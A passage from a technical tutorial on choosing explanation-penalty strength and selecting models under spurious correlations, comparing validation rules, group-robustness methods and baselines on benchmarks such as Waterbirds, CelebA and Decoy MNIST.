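| Leave one domain out | 10.0 | 10.0 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test domain | 30.0 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

With selection on the test domain, IRM beat standard training by 35 points on the third domain. It had no advantage under the other two rules. The search included settings at which the penalty worked, but those rules didn't select them. On the six remaining datasets, where the domains do not reverse a spurious correlation, standard training's average accuracy differed by only about two points between the rules.

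Leaving out a training domain failed because colour indicates the label in the same direction in both training domains, so a network that relied on colour still did well on whichever domain was left out. A validation set can therefore differ from the training data and still give high scores to networks that rely on the spurious correlation.

Leave-one-domain-out selection failed in another way when the first domain was the test domain. Standard training reached 46.0% accuracy with it, compared with 72.7% with selection on the training domains. This is probably because each network in the search trained on a single domain, learned its colour rule, and was then scored on a domain with the opposite rule. Such networks would average about 15%, so a network that guessed at random would have scored higher, at 50%. Tuning an explanation penalty this way could lead to a λ so large that the network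 ignores its input.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method come with its own selection rule, and that researchers label oracle results as such and limit access to the test domain. They allowed one query to the test domain for each of the 20 combinations and no early stopping. They do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, because the test domain in domain generalization is unseen by definition. Their objection does not apply to the hospital with labelled x-rays from its second site, as long as the hospital limits its claims to that site.

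*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the gap between in-distribution and oracle selection to measure how much information may have leaked from the test domain. For IRM on the third domain, that gap is 55 points. The paper recommends using several test domains instead of one, because it is harder to fit settings to several at once.

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), the validation environment had a level of spurious correlation between those of the training and test environments. *OoD-Bench* (2021) also selected models on data that followed neither the training nor the test distribution.

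An intermediate shift is more realistic when the future is uncertain, but it tends to favour a weaker penalty. In the two-feature example, a validation set with the spurious feature aligned in 75% of cases would lead to choosing λ = 1, which has 85.8% accuracy. λ = 10 would have 85.2%, but it is 24 points more accurate than λ = 1 on reversed data.

### Leaving out one environment at a time

Data from several environments allow a test of transfer without a fixed choice of validation shift. Suppose a developer has x-rays from four hospitals that use their tags in different ways:

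1. Set one hospital aside as the test hospital.
2. For each λ, leave out each of the other three in turn, train on the remaining two, and score the network on the hospital left out. Average the three scores.
3. Choose the best λ, train a new network on all three hospitals, and score it on the test hospital.
4. Repeat with each of the other hospitals as the test hospital, and average the four results.

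This is nested cross-validation with hospitals as the folds. With nine values of λ, it takes 28 training runs per test hospital, or 112 in total. The developer can replace the average in step 2 with the lowest of the three scores to guard against poor performance at any one hospital. *WOODS* (2022), a collection of time-series benchmarks, describes selection rules of both types.

*OoD-Bench* avoided leave-one-domain-out selection because it takes a lot of computation and removes much of the training data when there are few domains. With three hospitals instead of four, each network in the inner loop would train on data from only one hospital, as in the coloured MNIST experiment. The hospitals also have to differ in how the tags relate to the diagnosis, or using the tags would improve a network's score on every held-out hospital.

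### Selection with and without group labels

Computing worst-group accuracy requires recording the spurious feature for every validation example. Liu and colleagues tested whether developers could avoid this work by tuning three methods that use no group labels in training, once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. CVaR DRO concentrates on the training examples with the highest loss, and LfF trains a deliberately biased network to identify unusual examples for a second network. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

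| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned by average accuracy, all three methods did worse on Waterbirds than a network with standard training tuned by worst-group accuracy, which reached 72.6%. Liu and colleagues found that tuning by the average typically led to weaker weight decay and longer training. They concluded that the methods still need group labels in the validation data, though not in the training data.

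Yang and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion by using a different score. Without group labels, they selected models by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one class. They compared several scores for deciding when to stop training, and measured how far worst-group accuracy fell below its value at the best possible stopping point. Averaged over six datasets, the shortfall was 1.8 points with worst-class accuracy, 2.7 with balanced accuracy over the classes, and 15.0 with overall accuracy. On CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, it was 0.4 points with worst-class accuracy and 30.9 with overall accuracy.

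Worst-class accuracy works well when a network neglects a rare class, which was a common problem in these datasets, but it can fail to reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature that helps in every class. The standard Waterbirds network has a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, but its worst-class accuracy would be 95.1% on data with the training set's group proportions, because nearly all waterbirds in such data are on water. In these cases, the score is useful only if the validation data contain enough mismatched examples, whether or not labels identify them.

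*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) draws a similar conclusion. Its method, POTER, uses a small reference set to weight each training example. In one experiment, the researchers ignored all group labels and selected models by mean validation accuracy. They suggest that this can give strong worst-group performance when the validation data are representative of the test data. Waterbirds meets that condition because its validation and test sets have the same balance of backgrounds.

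Recent papers differ in how they handle group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy for model selection with every method it compares, including those designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it doesn't show how well the label-free ones would perform for someone without labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts its baselines by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all.

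The method in Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses no group labels at any stage. It alters the inputs of a fully trained network and selects the training examples whose predictions flip, since these are more likely to break the spurious correlation. Rebalancing the training data with these examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true group labels.

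Inferred group labels can also be unreliable. The 2026 reproducibility study tested labels from SpRAy, a technique that clusters a network's explanations. On one dataset, Follicles, validation scores based on these labels had no meaningful relation to test scores, so using them to select a model was about as good as picking one at random. The researchers suspect that SpRAy had found a different spurious correlation from the intended one. A developer who infers group labels should check a sample by hand before using the labels to choose λ.

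### Training on the shifted examples instead

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled data should use it to find a better model instead of only tuning settings. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), first trains a network in the standard way on the skewed training data. It then discards the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and trains a new one on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group.

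On Waterbirds, they kept all 133 validation images in the smallest group and randomly drew 133 from each of the other three, for a total of 532. They trained the new layer separately on ten such subsets and averaged the weights. They tuned only the strength of a regularization term that lets the layer drop unneeded features. They did this on half of the validation data, then retrained the layer using all of it.

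The table lists their worst-group test accuracies in per cent. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss and requires group labels for the whole training set.

| Method | Use of group-labelled validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | Tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 |
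| DFR | Tuning and training the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |

JTT and DFR both need group labels only in the validation data, and DFR did 6 to 7 points better by also training on those data. DFR works because a network trained the standard way often learns the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which every bird had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

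Retraining may not require group labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiments without group labels, DFR reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for standard training. The balanced backgrounds in the validation set probably account for much of the difference.

This is a serious challenge to explanation penalties. If a developer has 6,000 Decoy MNIST images with random shades, using them only to choose one number from a list of nine may waste most of their value. The last layer of the small network of Ross and colleagues has just 310 parameters, which 6,000 images could easily fit. A study that chooses λ on shifted examples therefore has to give the same examples to a network without the penalty:

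| Network | Use of the shifted examples |
|---|---|
| Penalty | All of them choose λ |
| No penalty | All of them retrain the last layer, with part held out first to tune its regularization |
| Penalty | Half choose λ, half retrain the last layer |

All three networks should have the same training and test sets. The first also uses a person's annotations of the irrelevant features, which the second does not need. If the first does no better than the second, the annotations were not worth the effort for a developer who already had the shifted examples. If the third does best, the penalty has improved the features themselves.

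The penalty is more likely to compete with fitting a new layer when shifted examples are scarce, since ranking a few values of λ may take fewer of them. It is unclear how few examples are enough for training. POTER reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a reference set of about 60 images, although it also used group-labelled validation data to select models. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), which corrects a trained network using half of the validation set, found that a larger and more diverse set gave better results.

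Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, shows that the data for retraining can also come from the training set. The method fits the features on one part of that set and the last layer on another, and its only setting is the size of the split. If the training data include some mismatched examples, a developer could add this method as a further comparison without using the shifted validation set.

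Retraining the last layer can also fail when the network never learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a 0 or a 1 in the top half and a second picture, which determined the label, in the bottom half. When the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer recovered the core feature well, even if the two halves had matched in every training image. Retraining failed only when the second picture was a photograph of a car or truck and the two halves had matched in every training image. An explanation penalty on the top half would act while the network was still learning its features, so it could push the network to learn the features of cars and trucks.

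## Choosing the strength without examples that break the spurious correlation

If all of a hospital's x-rays carry a misleading tag, and no other site can supply different x-rays, the hospital cannot build a shifted validation set. Choosing the penalty strength λ by accuracy on its own held-out x-rays favours a weak penalty. But the hospital knows which pixels the penalty targets, so it can alter them, measure how much importance the network gives them, and compare the sizes of the two parts of the loss. Several rules for choosing λ use this information, and each depends on an assumption that the hospital cannot confirm with in-distribution accuracy.

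### Balancing the two loss terms

Ross and colleagues gave the earliest of these rules in an appendix to their 2017 paper. They warn that validation accuracy may be a poor guide when the training and validation data share the same misleading features. They recommend raising λ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are roughly equal. They reason that this balance should push training away from networks that have a low cross-entropy but violate the annotations.

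Both terms change during training, so the developer must choose when to compare them. Ross and colleagues' caption refers to the initial values. A new network that assigns about equal probability to each of the ten digits has a cross-entropy of about ln 10, or 2.3, per image. If its penalty before weighting averaged 0.0023 per image, the rule would give λ = 1000.

Raising λ until the weighted penalty matches the squared error after training can fail completely. In the two-feature example, where the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature, no λ makes the two terms match. A stronger penalty also shrinks the spurious weight, so the weighted penalty never exceeds 37% of the squared error.

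The developer could instead compare the two loss terms in the unpenalised model. In the example, its squared error is 0.167 and its squared spurious weight is 0.444, so the terms are equal at λ = 0.375. The table shows the accuracy of models trained at this strength and at strengths ten times weaker and ten times stronger.

| λ | Accuracy, aligned (%) | Accuracy, reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 98.7 | 10.8 |
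| 0.375 (balanced) | 97.9 | 32.0 |
| 3.75 | 89.3 | 77.2 |

Ross and colleagues reported that being off by an order of magnitude in the penalty strength did not significantly affect accuracy. Here, an error of that size makes a large difference, and the balanced value is too weak.

Ross and colleagues support the rule with a curve of test accuracy against λ, where accuracy is highest in the region where the initial terms have similar magnitudes. The curve shows that the rule would have found a good λ in that experiment. Anyone can also apply the rule to a new dataset without looking at test images. But the curve does not show that the rule will work for another network, dataset or type of penalty. And if Ross and colleagues chose the rule after seeing the curve, the curve is not an independent test of it.

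*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, a comparison of several methods by Friedrich and colleagues, offers some support for balancing. They had trouble training networks when the two terms differed greatly in magnitude, and presumed that similar magnitudes would help. Their best strengths on Decoy MNIST were 10 for the input-gradient penalty and 1,000,000 for CDEP, whose penalty was very small before weighting. λ may therefore largely correct for the penalty's scale, which balancing does directly. However, they chose these values for the highest test accuracy, so they used information that the hospital lacks. They acknowledge that developers with real data may have no test set free of the spurious feature to tune on.

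The share of annotated images also affects λ. If a person annotates only 1% of the images, the summed penalty is about a hundredth as large, and balancing makes λ a hundred times larger. Each annotated image then has a hundred times as much influence on training, so one bad annotation can do more harm.

Balancing is most useful for finding the right order of magnitude. A developer can centre the grid on the balanced value, add two or three powers of ten on each side, and use another rule to choose a value from the grid.

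### Allowing a fixed loss of accuracy

A developer can also choose the strongest penalty that keeps in-distribution accuracy within a set margin, such as five points, of the best. This assumes that a network can stop using the spurious feature without losing more accuracy than that, and that a larger drop means the penalty has started to damage the network.

In the two-feature example, a five-point tolerance allows λ = 1 but rules out the more robust λ = 10. A finer grid would allow a λ of about 1.4, but accuracy on reversed data would still be only 65%. Removing the spurious feature completely lowers aligned accuracy by 14.6 points, so a model within the five-point tolerance must still use it.

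The same thing would probably happen on Decoy FashionMNIST, which replaces Decoy MNIST's digits with pictures of clothing. Friedrich and colleagues report a test accuracy of 89.1% for a network trained and tested without swatches, and 89.4% for one trained with swatches and the input-gradient penalty. A network that ignores the swatches should also score about 89% on in-distribution validation images. An unpenalised network can read the label from the swatch, and it reached 99.5% in training. If its validation accuracy were close to that, the penalised network would be about ten points worse, and the five-point rule would reject it.

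The developer can set a better tolerance by estimating how much accuracy is lost by ignoring the spurious feature. The developer blanks out the marked region in the training and validation images, trains a network without a penalty, and uses its validation accuracy as the floor. In the two-feature example, the floor is 84.1%, and accuracy stays at or above it even with an unlimited penalty. A neural network whose accuracy falls well below its floor has probably lost useful features as well.

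Blanking out a spurious feature can still reveal the label. Only benign images in the skin-cancer data have coloured patches, so a grey rectangle in place of each patch would still identify a lesion as benign. The developer would also have to put similar rectangles on malignant images.

### Penalties that also weaken useful features

A generous tolerance can allow a penalty that suppresses features the model needs. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) examined this risk for penalties on a model's coefficients rather than its explanations. Their models use known causes of the label, unidentified causes, and shortcuts. A pretrained network supplies the unidentified causes and shortcuts mixed together, so a standard penalty has to treat them alike.

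Hong and colleagues prove that in their linear setting a ridge penalty shrinks the weights on shortcuts, but also shrinks those on the unidentified causes. A lasso penalty, which favours models with few features, may keep a shortcut and drop the cause it is correlated with. In their synthetic experiments with linear models, every penalty worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes. When it was correlated with unidentified causes, or was a noisy copy of the label, only causal effect regularization worked. That method penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the label, and they had given it accurate estimates.

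Their experiments on real data included MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words served as the shortcut. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the model's reliance on those words but also made its predictions worse. A developer who looked only at the shortcut weights would have chosen the strongest penalty without noticing that the predictions had worsened.

The tolerance rule can also choose a poor strength. Suppose the penalty in the two-feature example falls equally on both weights. As it gets stronger, the two weights become nearly equal, and accuracy on reversed data approaches 50% but never exceeds it. Aligned accuracy falls only to 96.3%, so a five-point tolerance allows every strength. The developer then picks the strongest, and the resulting model does no better than guessing on reversed data.

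An explanation penalty has an advantage here because its mask marks the irrelevant pixels and so separates the spurious feature from the others. In the original example, the weight on the core feature triples as the penalty removes the weight on the spurious feature. But in a neural network, the same parameters process marked and unmarked pixels, so a penalty on one region can affect the other.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, by Heo, Piratla and colleagues, provides evidence of this side effect. In their version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy fills half of the image. They compared the gradient penalty with IBP-Ex, which trains the network to classify correctly whatever values the decoy pixels take within a set range. The median size of the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex. But the median ratio of the decoy's gradient to the digit's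 was 0.26 with the gradient penalty and 0.05 with IBP-Ex. The gradient penalty made the network less sensitive to the decoy, but apparently also to the digit.

The largest λ is therefore safe only if the developer has separate evidence that the network still uses the core features. The developer can get this evidence by editing images to make the marked region uninformative and then measuring the network's accuracy on them.

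### Swapping the marked region between images

The developer can break the spurious correlation in ordinary validation images as follows:

1. Give each validation image the marked region of another validation image, drawn at random, and keep the original label.
2. Score the networks trained at each λ on the edited images.
3. Repeat with several random pairings and average the scores.
4. Choose the λ with the highest average accuracy, with a rule for ties written in advance.

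In the two-feature example, the developer shuffles x₂ across the validation examples and leaves x₁ and the label unchanged. Accuracy on the shuffled examples rises from 53.9% at λ = 0 to 84.0% at λ = 10, and to 84.1% as λ grows without limit. This accuracy ranks the strengths correctly without any new data, whereas ordinary validation accuracy reverses the order.

On shuffled data, λ = 10 and an unlimited penalty give nearly the same accuracy, although they differ by 2.5 points on reversed data. Shuffling also gives some images a region from their own class. With two equally common classes, this happens to half the images. If one of the two classes makes up 90% of the images, it happens to 82% of them, and the edited set keeps much of the original correlation. Drawing the replacement region only from other classes avoids this problem and, in the two-feature example, gives the same accuracies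 as reversed data.

Heo and colleagues used a similar edit to test networks that classify plant leaves as healthy or diseased. Standard networks had learned to use the background, and no test images from outside the laboratory were available, so they replaced each background with the average pixel value of the training set. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% for the unpenalised network, 68.2% with the gradient penalty, and 80.1% with the penalty and IBP-Ex combined. They reached the same conclusions when they added noise to the background instead.

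### Unnatural edits and imperfect masks

A network that does not use the marked region may still fail on an edited image because the edit looks strange. Swapping regions between images of the same class controls for this, because the region still predicts the label but the edit leaves the same seams as a swap between classes. If accuracy falls from 98% to 95% with same-class swaps and to 70% with swaps between classes, the seams probably account for about three points of the drop and the changed information for the other 25.

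The choice of edit can also favour one training method. Friedrich and colleagues tested CounterExamples, which adds edited copies of the training images instead of a penalty. It reached 98.9% on Decoy MNIST, about the same as the input-gradient penalty. A network trained on images with randomised regions has already learned from that kind of edit, so its score on similarly edited validation images may overstate its robustness. Selecting with a different edit reduces this advantage.

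A swap tests only the pixels inside the mask. If the mask covers half of a swatch, the other half keeps its original shade, and a network that relies on it still gets a high score. Friedrich and colleagues trained with such masks on Decoy MNIST. The input-gradient penalty worked almost as well with half masks as with full ones, raising test accuracy by 19.6 and 19.9 points respectively. CounterExamples gained only 6.7 points with half masks, compared with 20.0 with full ones, because the edited images, like swapped ones, still contained part of the informative swatch.

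The developer should therefore make the swap mask slightly larger than the penalty mask, as long as it does not cover the object. Better still, a second person can mark a sample of the validation images without seeing the first person's masks.

Swapping a region's contents also fails to break the spurious correlation when the label is correlated with the region's presence. On the skin images, replacing one benign lesion's patch with another's still leaves a patch on a benign lesion. The developer has to paint out patches on benign images or paste patches onto malignant ones.

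Some spurious features have no region of their own. The colours in ColorMNIST are in the same pixels as the digits, and an x-ray machine may leave a faint texture over the whole image. Replacing all the affected pixels would also remove the digit or the lung. If the developer can change the feature without changing the object, for example by recolouring each digit at random, they can still use the edited images to choose λ. If not, neither a swap nor a score for a marked region can measure the network's reliance on the feature.

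### Scoring the explanations

Instead of editing images, a developer can measure how much importance the network gives to the marked region. Two scores of this kind are

$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\#\{p\in I:\tilde{s}_p>\alpha\}}{\#I}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{EPG}=\frac{\sum_{p\in R}s_p^+}{\sum_{p}s_p^+}$$

Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason measure (WR), the share of pixels in the irrelevant region I whose importance exceeds a threshold α. If I is a 16-pixel swatch and 4 of its pixels exceed α, WR is 25%. To compute WR, they set negative importance scores to zero, rescale the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and use the average over all test explanations as α. For choosing λ, α should come from validation images instead.

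*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) used the energy-based pointing game (EPG), which is the share of positive importance, s⁺, that falls in the relevant region R, marked by boxes around objects. If the positive scores add up to 6 inside the box and 2 outside, EPG is 75%. The paper also used intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the box and the pixels whose importance is above a threshold, divided by the area they cover together. Unlike EPG, IoU rewards explanations that fill the whole box, including any background in it.

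None of these scores is enough on its own to choose λ. In the two-feature example, the spurious feature's share of the total weight falls from 80% at λ = 0 to 44% at λ = 1 and 9% at λ = 10. It keeps falling as λ grows, so minimising it always selects the strongest penalty in the grid. A penalty that strong may make a neural network give the same prediction for every input.

Rao and colleagues treated classification and explanation as separate goals. They trained each configuration at three strengths and scored every saved version of the network on validation data by F1, EPG and IoU. They discarded a version if another was at least as good on all three scores and better on one. The remaining versions form a trade-off curve, and users can pick the version they prefer. To turn the curve into a selection rule, a developer can set a minimum accuracy in advance and choose the λ with the highest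 EPG among the versions that meet it.

On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, higher EPG usually came with lower F1. Rao and colleagues explain that the test photographs resemble the training ones, so an object's surroundings remain useful clues. They also used a version of Waterbirds in which every training and validation bird had the matching background, which is the situation a developer without mismatched examples faces. Adding a loss term that raises EPG, with boxes on only 1% of the training images, increased worst-group test accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%, but the network still misclassified many of the waterbirds on land.

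Choosing the penalty's strength with the same explanation method that the penalty targets is circular, because the penalty lowers that method's scores whether or not the network stops using the feature. Friedrich and colleagues' results on Decoy MNIST show this. The table gives WR in per cent according to three explanation methods. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to find important regions, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of an image.

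| Training | WR, input gradient | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, LIME | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 97.1 |
| CounterExamples | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 98.9 |

The two penalties named after explanation methods each give the lowest WR when it is measured with their own method. Both also lower WR on the other methods, so the improvement is not purely circular. But LIME still gives a WR of 32.1% for a network with 98.8% accuracy, so a developer cannot require WR to reach zero on every method.

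A lower WR does not always mean a more accurate network. On Decoy FashionMNIST, the Grad-CAM penalty had a WR of 2.1% by input gradient and 4.6% by Grad-CAM, compared with 8.1% and 24.4% for CounterExamples, but its test accuracy was nine points lower, at 78.6%. On skin images with patches, the same penalty cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy on images without patches stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues see the lower score as proof that the method is useful even without a gain in accuracy. The skin images may contain other spurious features, which they suspected after finding that one network focused on dark corners. But the explanation score can also improve without any useful change in the predictions, and these results do not rule that out. These results compare training methods rather than values of λ, so WR could still be more reliable within one method.

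An input gradient can be zero even when the network depends entirely on the spurious feature. The training swatches in Decoy MNIST have ten shades, spaced 25 apart. A network's output could be flat around each shade and jump between them. The gradient on the swatch would then be zero for every training and in-distribution validation image, and so would the penalty and the gradient-based WR. Replacing a shade of 255 with one of 30 could still change the prediction from 0 to 9.

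Heo and colleagues produced a similar failure with two input features. A gradient penalty made their network insensitive to small changes in the irrelevant feature at the training points, but the boundary between the classes still curved with that feature. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

A second explanation method can reveal some of these failures, especially if it compares the network's outputs on altered inputs, as LIME does. Scoring a different layer is a weaker check because the two scores are related. Rao and colleagues found that guiding explanations at a deep layer also improved them at the input. The most direct check is to swap the region and see whether accuracy changes. This result should take precedence over an explanation score when the two disagree, provided the same-class control shows that the edit itself does little harm.

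A good score also does not prove that the masks caused the improvement. Friedrich and colleagues gave CDEP masks that marked neither the swatch nor the digit, and test accuracy on Decoy MNIST still rose by 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 with correct masks. They concluded that CDEP probably fails this sanity check. At a strength of 1,000,000, CDEP's benefit may come partly from general effects on training. A λ that works for this reason may stop working when the network or training time changes.

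### Worst-class accuracy and inferred groups

Worst-class accuracy needs no masks or group labels, and it worked well for Yang and colleagues. But in the two-feature example, selecting by it again gives λ = 0, because both classes have the same accuracy on aligned data.

It can also point the wrong way when the feature favours one class. Heo and colleagues report accuracies on skin images for three groups. Since about half the benign images have patches, averaging the two benign groups gives an approximate accuracy for the benign class:

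| Training | Benign, no patch (%) | Benign, patch (%) | Malignant (%) | Lowest class, approximately (%) | Lowest group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Gradient penalty with perturbed training images | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 |

Worst-class accuracy would select the unpenalised network, while worst-group accuracy would select the last one. Worst-class accuracy pools all benign lesions, so high accuracy on those with patches offsets poor accuracy on those without. The developer can compute worst-group accuracy without collecting new labels, because the masks already show which images have a patch. The validation images can then be grouped by label and patch, although none are malignant with a patch.

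Developers without such masks can try to infer the groups from a network's mistakes. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) proposes Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), which works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one classifier on each.
2. During training, have each classifier imitate the confident mistakes that the other makes on examples outside its own half. This makes both rely more on the spurious correlation.
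3. Choose the classifiers' settings by the number of mistakes they imitate.
4. Use the mistakes of the chosen pair to assign a group to every training and validation example.

The developer then chooses λ by worst-group accuracy over the inferred groups. XRM takes about as much computation as training one ordinary network. According to the paper, methods that use XRM's groups perform as well as they do with true group labels. That result is for general robustness methods, so using the groups to choose the strength of an explanation penalty would need a separate test.

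Later work on related approaches has had mixed results, including Kumar's success on Waterbirds and the failure of SpRAy's groups on Follicles.

These methods can only find mismatched examples that are already in the data. Waterbirds has 240 mismatched birds among its 4,795 training images, so a network that relies on the background makes mistakes that identify some of them. In Decoy MNIST, every training and in-distribution validation image has a swatch whose shade matches its digit. The few mistakes of a network that relies on the swatch would have other causes, and groups built from them would provide no information about the swatch.

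### Which rule to use

The best rule depends on the data and annotations the developer has. If more than one row of the table applies, the higher row gives more direct evidence.

| What the developer has | How to choose λ | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples that break the correlation | Accuracy on a shifted validation set | Whether the smallest group has enough images |
| Mismatched examples that the masks can identify | Worst-group accuracy, with groups formed from labels and masks | Which combinations are missing |
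| No known mismatched examples, but complete masks and a realistic edit | Highest accuracy after swapping regions between classes | Accuracy after swapping within a class |
| A spurious feature without a region of its own, such as colour, that software can change | Highest accuracy after changing the feature at random | Whether people can still classify the edited images |
| Mismatched examples that nobody has identified | Worst-group accuracy over inferred groups | A sample from each group, by hand |
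| Masks for validation images, but no realistic edit | Least importance in the marked region, by a method the penalty does not target, among strengths above an accuracy floor | Whether another explanation method agrees |
| Masks for training images only | The balanced value, reduced if accuracy falls below the floor | Results at ten times less and ten times more, with no claim that the network ignores the feature |

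## Comparing the penalty fairly with baselines and controls

A developer can choose λ on suitable validation data, use the test set only once, and still make the penalty look better than it is. The unpenalised network may have had less tuning, or a simpler method might have made equally good use of the annotations. The extra loss term may also have helped only by making training noisier, in which case the annotations contributed nothing. The following controls test these possibilities, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

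1. Train the network at λ = 0 with the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes as the penalised network.
2. Tune every method with the same selection data, the same score and the same number of trials.
3. Give the annotations to simpler methods, such as deleting the marked region.
4. Train with the same penalty but with random or deliberately wrong masks.
5. Repeat the whole procedure, including the search for λ, with new data splits and random seeds.

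If the gain disappears at one step, the developer can skip the remaining steps. Rieger and colleagues skipped the first step for the input-gradient penalty on skin images.

### Equal tuning

Suppose two methods are equally good, in the sense that a randomly chosen setting of either one gives a true accuracy anywhere between 80% and 90% with equal probability. If the developer can measure accuracy perfectly, the best of n settings has an expected accuracy of

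$$80+10\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The expected best score is 85.0% for one trial and 89.5% for twenty. If a developer tries twenty settings of the penalised network and one of the baseline, the average gap will be 4.5 points, and the penalised network will win 20 times out of 21. Selection optimism would add to this gap. Giving the baseline five trials reduces the gap to 1.2 points, and twenty trials remove it.

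When methods differ in quality, the number of trials can decide which one wins. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on a five-class sentiment task. Logistic regression had higher expected validation accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the convolutional network did better beyond that. In another experiment, they measured the budget in hours and compared three ways of representing words. The simplest was best below two hours, a large pretrained representation with fixed weights was best between about six hours and a day, and training that representation further was best at ten days.

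Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. The developer can compute the whole curve from one random search. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original formula gives values that are too low on average, and derived an unbiased one. With B scores sorted from lowest, V₍₁₎, to highest, V₍B₎, the expected best of n trials is

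$$\hat U_n=\sum_{j=n}^{B}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,V_{(j)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the j-th lowest score is the highest in a random subset of n. For example, if four trials scored 80, 84, 88 and 90, the best scores in the six possible pairs are 84, 88, 90, 88, 90 and 90, which average 88.3. The original formula gives 87.6 because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. In a simulation with 25 trials, Tang and colleagues found that this bias made the worse of two networks look better.

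For an explanation penalty, the score on the curve should come from a shifted validation set or from edited images, not from in-distribution data.

The baseline also needs the same selection data and score as the penalized model. A study that uses 6,000 Decoy MNIST images with random shades to choose λ should also use them to choose the baseline's weight decay and learning rate. The choice of score alone can produce a large gap, as it did for JTT on Waterbirds.

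Comparing methods after the same number of trials can still be unfair. The penalised network has one more setting to search, so twenty random trials cover its settings more thinly. Its training runs may also take longer. At the speeds Rieger and colleagues measured on Decoy MNIST, twenty CDEP runs take as long as about thirty runs with the input-gradient penalty. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time should give each method the same amount of time. A developer who wants to know which method is better when well tuned should extend both searches until more trials bring little improvement.

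### Baselines that use the same information

A penalised network is trained with information that an ordinary network lacks, a person's marks on the irrelevant features. If the penalised network performs better, that shows the information is useful, but a simpler method might use it just as well.

The simplest alternative to the penalty is to delete or randomise the marked region in the training images. In the two-feature example, no penalty strength does better on reversed data than deleting the spurious feature. On Decoy MNIST, the developer can give each training swatch a random shade. Friedrich and colleagues found that training on edited images of this kind worked as well as the input-gradient penalty. The case for the penalty therefore has to come from settings where deletion has problems, such as when masks are imprecise, only some images have them, or the marked region also contains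 something useful.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) ran this comparison on chest x-rays. The first dataset combined x-rays from two imaging centres, and the task was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one centre, while in the validation and test sets 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the centres' x-rays differed. The second dataset had the same design, but the condition was pneumonia, the direction from which the x-ray was taken replaced the imaging centre, and the masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

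Their masked baseline trains an ordinary network on images in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled, then tests it on unaltered images. They compared it with the input-gradient penalty, GradMask and ActDiff. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activations for an image and for its masked copy. The table gives test AUC averaged over ten runs. The columns headed "balanced" are for versions of the data without the spurious correlation.

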